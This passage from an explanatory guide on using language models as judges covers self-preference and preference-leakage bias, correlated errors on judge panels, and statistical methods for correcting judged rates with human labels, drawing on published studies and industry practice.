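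Bansal and Maini recommend that private evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations handle training and evaluation. A team validating a judge for its own use has no customers to please, but it can still separate the roles by having people who didn't write its chatbot's training examples label the validation set. If it publishes the judge's agreement with those labels, it can keep the items secret but release the rubric, the agreement between annotators and a few retired examples.

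## Does a judge favour models that are related to it?

It is hard to keep training and evaluation in separate hands when language models do both. A judge can be related to the model it grades in three ways:

- **The judge grades its own answers.** Researchers call a bias towards them self-preference.
- **The judge grades a model of the same family**, such as another size or version from the same developer. A bias here is family bias.
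- **The judge grades a model that learned from the judge's outputs.** A bias here is preference leakage.

Self-preference is a risk if the town council's chatbot and its judge both run on GPT-5.6 Sol. If only the judge runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the chatbot is a small local model whose supplier trained it on GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, the risk is preference leakage, and the council may not know about the connection.

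### Why a gap in scores doesn't prove bias

A judge may give its own family the highest scores because that family's answers are the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw gap can be. Judges from four open-weight families compared those families' answers to 194 prompts, seeing each pair of answers in both orders. The table gives the results for two families. "Support" is the share of comparisons that a family's answers won, counting ties and pairs where swapping the order changed the winner as half a win.

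| | Qwen 2.5 | Yi 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Support from the family's own judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| That judge's average support for the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Raw gap | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support for the family from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Gap on the same answers | +0.076 | +0.076 |

When different judges are compared on the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges show the same bias towards their own families. The raw gap makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. Across all four families, the bias averaged 6.7 percentage points. This may be too low, because more than half of the pairs changed winner when the order of the answers changed, and counting those pairs as ties hides any family preference in them.

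When two judges score the same answers differently, human labels are needed to tell which is right, because the related judge may have noticed a real merit that the others overlook. Awuni and colleagues had two people label 400 pairs and used the 266 on which they agreed. The family effect was almost unchanged after adjusting for the human verdicts, although the labels were noisy (the two people's kappa was 0.48).

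When an answer key shows that a judge picked its own wrong answer, the judge may have been unable to solve the question rather than biased. In that case, it would also pick another model's wrong answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answers than another model's similarly wrong answers. If the rates are 40% and 35%, the judge's self-preference is 5 percentage points.

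### Training students on a judge's answers

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested judges on models trained on the judges' own outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They used the base versions of both models because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then served as judges and compared the fine-tuned models' answers to the questions in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

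Let WR(i, j) be the share of comparisons that student i wins when teacher j is the judge. The preference leakage score for two students compares each student's win rate under its own teacher with its average under both teachers. It simplifies to

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [(WR(i,i) − WR(i,j)) / (WR(i,i) + WR(i,j)) + (WR(j,j) − WR(j,i)) / (WR(j,j) + WR(j,i))]

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini picks that student in 40%. Both fractions are then 0.2, and the score is 20%. Both judges compare the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself.

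| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect is large whenever Gemini is one of the teachers and almost absent otherwise. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may prefer similar answers. Each would then favour the other's student as well as its own, and the score would not reflect this because it measures only the difference between the two judges.

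Li and colleagues also varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral models trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| An earlier student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
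| A close relative of the judge (GPT-4o wrote, GPT-4 Turbo judged) | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative (GPT-4o wrote, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged) | 2.8% |

The bias was thus almost as strong after a second generation of training, but much weaker between models in the same family. It grew with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared. It fell to 5.2% when the teacher only chose the better of two answers for the student to learn from.

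The judges favoured their students even though they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify their students' answers. However, a small classifier trained on the answers could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers carried traces of the teacher. In a follow-up test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

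Mathematics questions showed the least leakage, while writing and programming questions showed more. Among the attributes that judges mentioned in their reasons, completeness showed less than fairness. The likely explanation is that a question with one right answer leaves little room for taste. When several answers are acceptable, the judge needs some other reason to choose, and the student has learned to write much as the judge does. (GPT-4o sorted the questions and reasons into these categories, so the boundaries are rough.)

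The main experiment had no human labels, but a smaller test compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The rate at which GPT-4 contradicted the human verdict in favour of the related model was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it did so against that model. With a prompt intended to reduce the bias, the gap was 18.3 points.

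Li and colleagues call all this contamination, although no test question has to leak. The judge's preferences leak into the student's training data, which can inflate the student's score just as leaked test items can. Preference leakage is also hard to detect from outside, because most developers don't disclose whose outputs they trained on.

### Self-preference from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the evidence came mostly from an older kind of evaluator. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested 20 evaluators built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2. These evaluators score a summary by the probability the underlying model assigns to its words, rather than by writing a verdict. They tended to give inflated scores to summaries from that same model, especially when they had only the source article and no reference summary. The method almost guarantees this, since a model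 usually assigns a high probability to its own text.

Judges that write verdicts may still favour their own family's answers partly because they find them more probable. In the four-family study, judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability, on average, of a token of another family's. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. This doesn't prove that the higher probability caused the bias, because good answers may also be more predictable.

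Self-preference also appears in current models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. A model's bias is the average rank its answers got from the other seven judges minus the rank it gave them itself. The bias was positive for all eight models, meaning that each ranked its own answers better than the other judges did, and it averaged 1.22 places. The table shows three of the models, with ranks calculated from the published win rates and biases.

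| Judge | Comparisons its own answers win | Rank it gives them | Rank the other judges give them | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always preferred its own answers, but the other judges also ranked them near the top. It could therefore hardly have ranked them more than one place higher than the other judges did, so comparing the sizes of the judges' biases doesn't show which judge is the most partial.

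Hiding the models' names evidently doesn't prevent the bias, since the judges weren't given them. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only 0.09 places, and removing the rubric made almost no difference. The average bias towards either model in a judge's family was 1.27 places, but this includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't isolate family bias. The study's review by physicians was unfinished, so it can't show whether doctors would agree with a model's own ranking or with the other judges.

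### Checks that found little family bias

*One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents GAUGE, a benchmark in which AI agents build financial models of companies. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the qualitative criteria, and Claude agents took the top two places. To check whether the judge favoured its own model family, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade 96 of the results, from eight agents on 12 tasks.

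The new judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 with all the agents. On a 100-point scale, it lowered the Claude agents' scores by 5.2 points on average and the other agents' by 4.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71). If Claude Opus 4.8 had strongly favoured its own family, the Claude agents should have lost much more than the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol also lowered the scores of the two agents from its own family, OpenAI's, by 5.5 and 5.6 points, and it still ranked a Claude agent first.

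In *SciGen-Verifier*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) checked a judge from ByteDance's Seed family. The models under test had to find mistakes in scientific drawings and write instructions for correcting them. The judge decided whether the instructions would work, using a reference instruction for comparison. On 300 items labelled by experts, it agreed with the experts on 94.3% of outputs from Seed models and 94.8% of outputs from other models.

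Equal agreement doesn't rule out bias, because the judge's mistakes could favour Seed models and penalise the others. Replacing the Seed judge with GPT-5-mini was a more convincing check. No model's score moved by more than 0.65 points, and the ranking stayed the same. One model, SciGen-Verifier, had learned from answers written by Seed-2.0-Pro, so preference leakage could have raised its score under the Seed judge, but it lost only 0.35 points under GPT-5-mini.

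In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges seemed to favour their own selections. The apparent preference disappeared after the study controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that hardly distinguished good items from bad.

### Why the results differ

The use of newer models can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias in the medical study but showed no sign of bias in the financial benchmark.

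**Sample size** explains part of the difference. The p-value in the financial check implies a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the bias towards Claude could be as large as about 2.5 points. Under the original judge, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra were only 2.0 points apart on these tasks. The check therefore makes a large bias unlikely, but a bias that could swap two neighbouring models remains plausible. In the drawing benchmark, the difference in agreement would have a standard error of about 2.6 points if the 300 items were split evenly between the groups. Its expert standard also included only items on which all three experts agreed, which excludes the contested cases where a bias could have the most effect.

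**Objective attributes** reduce self-preference only if the judge can check them easily. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used yes-or-no criteria that a program could also verify. They divided how often a judge wrongly passed its own output on a criterion it had failed by how often the judge did so for unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. For simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of 12 judges had ratios significantly above 1. When judges had to decide whether code would pass a given test, GPT-5's ratio was 20.

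That ratio looks large partly because GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests, so it rarely made errors on other models' programs. Harder cases don't fully explain the ratio, since it was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. But GPT-5 may have passed its own faulty programs because it had misunderstood the problems, not because it preferred its own style.

**The format of the judgment** may matter most. The medical study and Preference Leakage both had judges compare answers side by side, while the financial and drawing benchmarks had them score one output at a time against written criteria. Pombal and colleagues tested both formats on the simple instructions and found much stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons. Some self-preference remains with separate scoring. On HealthBench's medical criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of 4 to 5 points out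 of 100, measured against the majority verdict of five other judges.

### When a panel of different families helps

A panel can cancel family bias if every candidate has the same number of judges from its own family. Suppose a panel averages the verdicts of four judges from different families, and each judge favours its own family by 6.7 points. Each of the four families then gains 6.7 / 4 ≈ 1.7 points, so the bias cancels in comparisons between them. A candidate from a fifth family gains nothing, which puts it at a 1.7-point disadvantage.

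Awuni and colleagues found that a panel's make-up changes its results. Panels in which one judge was related to one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of four model families in 18.5% of comparisons. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five families on the simple instructions reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it, and that the quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families.

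Shared errors are a harder problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much they reduce a panel's value, using nine judges from seven families. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset, φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Five judges were already worth about 2.0, and at this correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6.

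| Task | Majority of nine judges | Best single judge | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 2.2 |
| The same question on other texts (SNLI) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 2.4 |
| Which explanation is more likely? (AlphaNLI) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 2.5 |
| Which answer is better? (RewardBench) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 2.0 |

A team can identify the best single judge only with hindsight. Some of the errors the judges share may reflect debatable human labels, but even on MNLI items where at least 80 of 100 people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.7 independent votes.

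Judges from different model families still made correlated errors. The correlation was about 0.39 between families, compared with about 0.44 within a family, and each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's value to that of 1.9 independent votes.

A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. On MNLI, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Disagreement still helps identify likely errors, because the majority was right on only 63% of the other items. A team with limited time for human review could start with the items where judges disagree, but it should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

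## How can a judge's errors be corrected, and how many human labels does that take?

Voting can't remove errors that all the judges on a panel share. Human labels can be used to correct an overall figure, such as a hallucination rate, for these errors, because they show how often a judge misses hallucinations and how often it reports ones that aren't there. They don't show which of the judge's verdicts on unlabeled answers are wrong.

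### From the judged rate to the true rate

A judge's flags fall on two kinds of answers: faulty ones that it catches and sound ones that it wrongly flags. So

judged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Judge A from the earlier kappa example has a sensitivity of 0.843 and a specificity of 0.910. If it flags 30% of a chatbot's replies, the corrected rate is (0.30 + 0.910 − 1) / (0.843 + 0.910 − 1) = 0.210 / 0.753, or about 28%.

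The correction is small here because Judge A's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. They would cancel exactly if the true rate were 36%. At lower true rates, the judge overstates the rate, so a chatbot that hallucinated in 5% of its replies would appear to do so in 13%.

A judge still needs correction even if it agrees closely with people or passes the alternative annotator test. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with people on 90% of answers can still put a system's score 10 points too high or too low. Two systems might have to be more than 20 points apart before the judge's raw verdicts were certain to rank them correctly.

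Judge B, with a sensitivity of 0.993 and a specificity of 0.337, would flag about 76% of the same replies. The formula also corrects this to 28%, but much less reliably, because it divides any error in the judged rate by its denominator, known as Youden's index. The index is 0.753 for Judge A and 0.330 for Judge B, so the correction multiplies sampling error by about 1.3 for Judge A and 3.0 for Judge B. At an index of 0, the judge's flags are unrelated to the truth and no correction is possible.

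### How precise is the corrected rate?

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a limited number of labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. Apart from small adjustments, the variance behind it is

[r(1 − r)/n + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₂] / (s + c − 1)²

Here r is the judged rate over n replies and t is the corrected rate. The sensitivity s is estimated from m₁ faulty answers and the specificity c from m₂ sound ones. The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance on either side of t.

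Suppose the judge checks 10,000 replies and people label a random sample of 300 of them, finding 84 faulty and 216 sound. If the error rates are as above, the margin of error is about ±4.8 percentage points for Judge A and ±14 for Judge B. Having the judge check more replies would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 300 human labels.

Those 300 labels would give a margin of ±5.1 points without any judge. The correction therefore barely improves the estimate with Judge A and makes it much worse with Judge B. Lee and colleagues calculate that, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be worthwhile. Even at 90%, the corrected rate is more precise than the labels alone only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

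None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' replies. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini already met it.

On Chatbot Arena, the correction reduced the bias in GPT-4.1-mini's estimates of six models' win rates, and the intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

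Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge rejects 70% of wrong answers, accepts 90% of correct ones and accepts 30% of answers overall. The case is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend below that. If the same judge accepted half of the answers, the formula would require about 900 labels.

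### When the error rates change

The main advantage of this correction is that the labeled answers can come from another system. The validation set can contain a much larger share of faulty answers than the new chatbot produces, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both.

A judge's error rates may change when it grades a new chatbot, whose replies might be longer or contain subtler mistakes. Suppose that Judge A's specificity is 0.85 on the new replies instead of 0.91. If the true rate is 28%, Judge A flags 34% of the replies, and the correction formula with the old specificity also gives 34%, an error of 6 points. For Judge B, the same drop in specificity would produce an error of 13 points.

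Such an error can reverse the result of a comparison between two systems. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from MMLU-Pro, whose correct answers are known. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the judge (95% intervals in brackets).

| Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
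| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the correction with shared error rates estimated it to be far worse, with an interval that excluded the true value. The judge's Youden's index was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was then too wide to be useful.

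The mathematics result shows that sharing error rates between models can mislead even when the judge looks sound. The judge's index was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference within sampling error, yet sharing the error rates produced a false lead for Qwen. A close comparison therefore needs a separate validation sample for each system, which doubles the labelling. Fiedler recommends reporting each system's sensitivity, specificity and index, with intervals, and weakening the claim when these are poor.

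Other methods model the judge's errors more flexibly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the error rates into the estimation and can let them vary between groups of outputs. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes regression models that score the systems and assess the judge at the same time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judged rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity:

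1. Have the judge check every reply.
2. Have people label a random subset.
3. On that subset, subtract the judge's rate from the human rate.
4. Add the difference to the judge's rate on the remaining replies.

For example, suppose the judge flags 30% of the unlabelled replies. On the 300 labelled replies, it flags 29% and people find 26% faulty. The judge's rate is 3 points above the human rate, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 3 points = 27%. The same steps work for graded scores, where they resemble using an anchor set.

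A later version gives the judge a weight, w:

estimate = human rate + w × (judge's rate on unlabelled replies − judge's rate on labelled replies)

Setting w = 1 gives the procedure above, and setting w = 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human ones. With that weight, the estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone, so using a poor judge does little harm. The table compares the methods for the 10,000 replies and 300 randomly sampled labels described earlier.

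| Method | Margin with Judge A | Margin with Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.1 points | ±5.1 points |
| Correction by sensitivity and specificity | ±4.8 | ±14 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 | ±4.8 |

The extra precision depends on a stricter condition than the other correction does, because the labelled replies must be a random sample of the ones the team wants to measure. A new system therefore needs new labels. Lee and colleagues show that the method becomes biased if the fault rate in the labelled set differs from that in the test set, whereas the correction by sensitivity and specificity doesn't. A team with an old validation set and no budget for new labels has to use that correction and assume that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

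Prediction-powered inference can also be inaccurate when the judge is weak. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7. The true lead was 4.8 points, just below that interval.

### The limit on label savings

Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels any such method could save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, then even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label is worth at most

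1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better with yes-or-no verdicts and random sampling. In the running example, ρ² is 0.54 for Judge A and 0.12 for Judge B, so a label counts for 2.2 labels with Judge A and 1.1 with Judge B. The table gives the approximate number of human labels needed at a true rate of 28%.

| Desired margin | No judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
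| ±5 points | 310 | 140 | 270 |
| ±3 points | 860 | 390 | 760 |
| ±2 points | 1,930 | 880 | 1,700 |

Their best-known result is that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy on its task. Using such a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

This limit doesn't apply to Judge A because it agrees with people on 89% of replies, while the chatbot gets only 72% right. The limit would apply if the chatbot hallucinated in only 5% of its replies. If Judge A's error rates stayed the same, each human label would then count for only 1.3 labels.

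Dorner and colleagues checked the limit with judges from 2024. On MMLU, a judge more than doubled the value of a label only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. GPT-4 never doubled it on MT-Bench. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering, and Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier. A reference answer or source passage often makes it easier. In Su and colleagues' study, the judge given both the answers and the evidence agreed with students at a kappa of about 0.96. If that figure held elsewhere, each human label could be worth about 13 used without a judge. The limit is also higher when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model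 it judges, and a judge that makes half as many could in principle quadruple the value of a label.

More recent evidence supports the point that bias matters more than noise. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared how many verdicts five judges and human voters needed to identify the better of two systems. On 22 of 23 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably gave the same answer as people after 25 verdicts, while people needed at least 50 votes on eight pairs. The other three judges failed to match the human result on 6, 8 and 16 pairs, respectively, at any sample size tested, and collecting more of their verdicts would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

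### Rare faults

When faults are rare, most flags are wrong even if the judge is good. Suppose 1% of 10,000 replies are faulty. Judge A catches 84 of the 100 faulty replies but also flags 9% of the 9,900 sound ones, which is 891 false alarms. Only 84 of its 975 flags are right, a precision of about 9%. Its specificity would have to be above 99% for half of its flags to be right.

Correcting the overall rate is also difficult. Judge A flags 9.75% of the replies, and the formula subtracts 9 points for false alarms, based on a specificity of 0.91. If the true specificity is 0.90, the judge flags more replies and the corrected rate is 2.3% instead of 1%. If it is 0.92, the judge flags fewer and the corrected rate is negative. Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased, but each human label counts for only 1.07 labels used without the judge.

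A random sample of 300 replies would contain about three faulty ones, too few to measure sensitivity. Sampling flagged and passed replies separately is better. With 150 labels from each group, the estimated rate would be about as precise as with nearly 700 labels from randomly sampled replies. The limit above assumes uniform sampling, so it doesn't rule out this improvement.

### How MagicSchool reduced false alarms

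MagicSchool, which provides AI tools for schools, had this problem with judges that check its products for failures such as unsafe advice or false claims. Analysts review the flags afterwards, and a separate system handles urgent cases. In *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report that a second LLM judge re-examined 140,000 flagged failures from six months of evaluations and didn't confirm 94% of them.

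The team revised 21 judges in three ways:

- **Repeated judging.** Most judges now run up to three, four or five times on the same reply, and the reply fails only if every run fails it. The process stops at the first pass, which keeps costs down.
- **Model choice.** The team picked a model for each attribute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled most questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 most checks of structure and mathematics.
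- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous or to dominate the reply. The old rubric for flattery had failed any reply with three phrases of excessive praise close together, even if it also contained specific corrections.

On 2,482 invented test cases, precision rose from 0.6% with the old judges (24 of 4,002 flags were right) to 48.9% with the new ones (43 of 88). The team also wrote 570 blatant failures to check that the new judges hadn't become too lenient. The new judges caught all of them, while the old ones caught between 73% and 100%, depending on the attribute.

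The study doesn't show how much each change contributed. If Judge A's errors were independent from run to run, requiring three runs to agree before flagging a fault would raise its precision at a 1% fault rate from 9% to 89%, although it would catch only 60% of the faults. But a model often repeats its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. Five of MagicSchool's judges run only once. One of these, which checks whether the language suits a pupil's grade, went from flagging 11.3% of the test cases to none, so a new model and rubric were enough there without repeated runs.

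The precision figures have other weaknesses. The team tuned the judges on the same test cases that it used to measure the improvement. It also checked the old flags partly with fixed rules but all the new ones by hand. Precision depends on how common faults are, so it could be much lower in ordinary use than the 49% measured on invented edge cases. Nobody measured how many moderate failures the new judges miss, although these are the failures that stricter conditions for a flag are most likely to exclude.

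Requiring unanimity suits judges that flag too much, but some judges flag too little. The 14 judges in *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, recognised over 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that modelling each judge's bias with five human-labelled datasets reduced it further, to 1.2%. A team therefore needs some human labels even to choose a voting rule.

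### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part method for auditing LLM judges that Google published in October 2026. In this method, a team scores the same output several times to check that the results are stable, then compares the judge with human experts using a measure that allows for chance agreement. The team also uses several judges, including a separate judge for each attribute and at least two different models on the same output.

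The comparison with experts matters most, because a judge can be perfectly stable and still too lenient. Google also suggests that consensus between models can reveal deteriorating evaluations without immediate human review, but this works only for errors the models don't share. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that on three language tasks, a panel of 32 judges was equivalent to only 2.3 to 3.8 human votes by one measure and 4.2 to 6.5 by another. Choosing the judges well mattered more than adding more of them.

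As Lagonsin describes them, none of the three parts corrects the final rate. A team that wants to publish that rate should also record the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the human comparison, and it may need more labels than is commonly advised. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, another Google guide, recommends 30 to 50 human-rated examples for aligning a judge. That is enough to expose a badly worded rubric, but at a true rate of 28%, combining 50 random labels with Judge A's verdicts would still leave a margin of about ±8 points.
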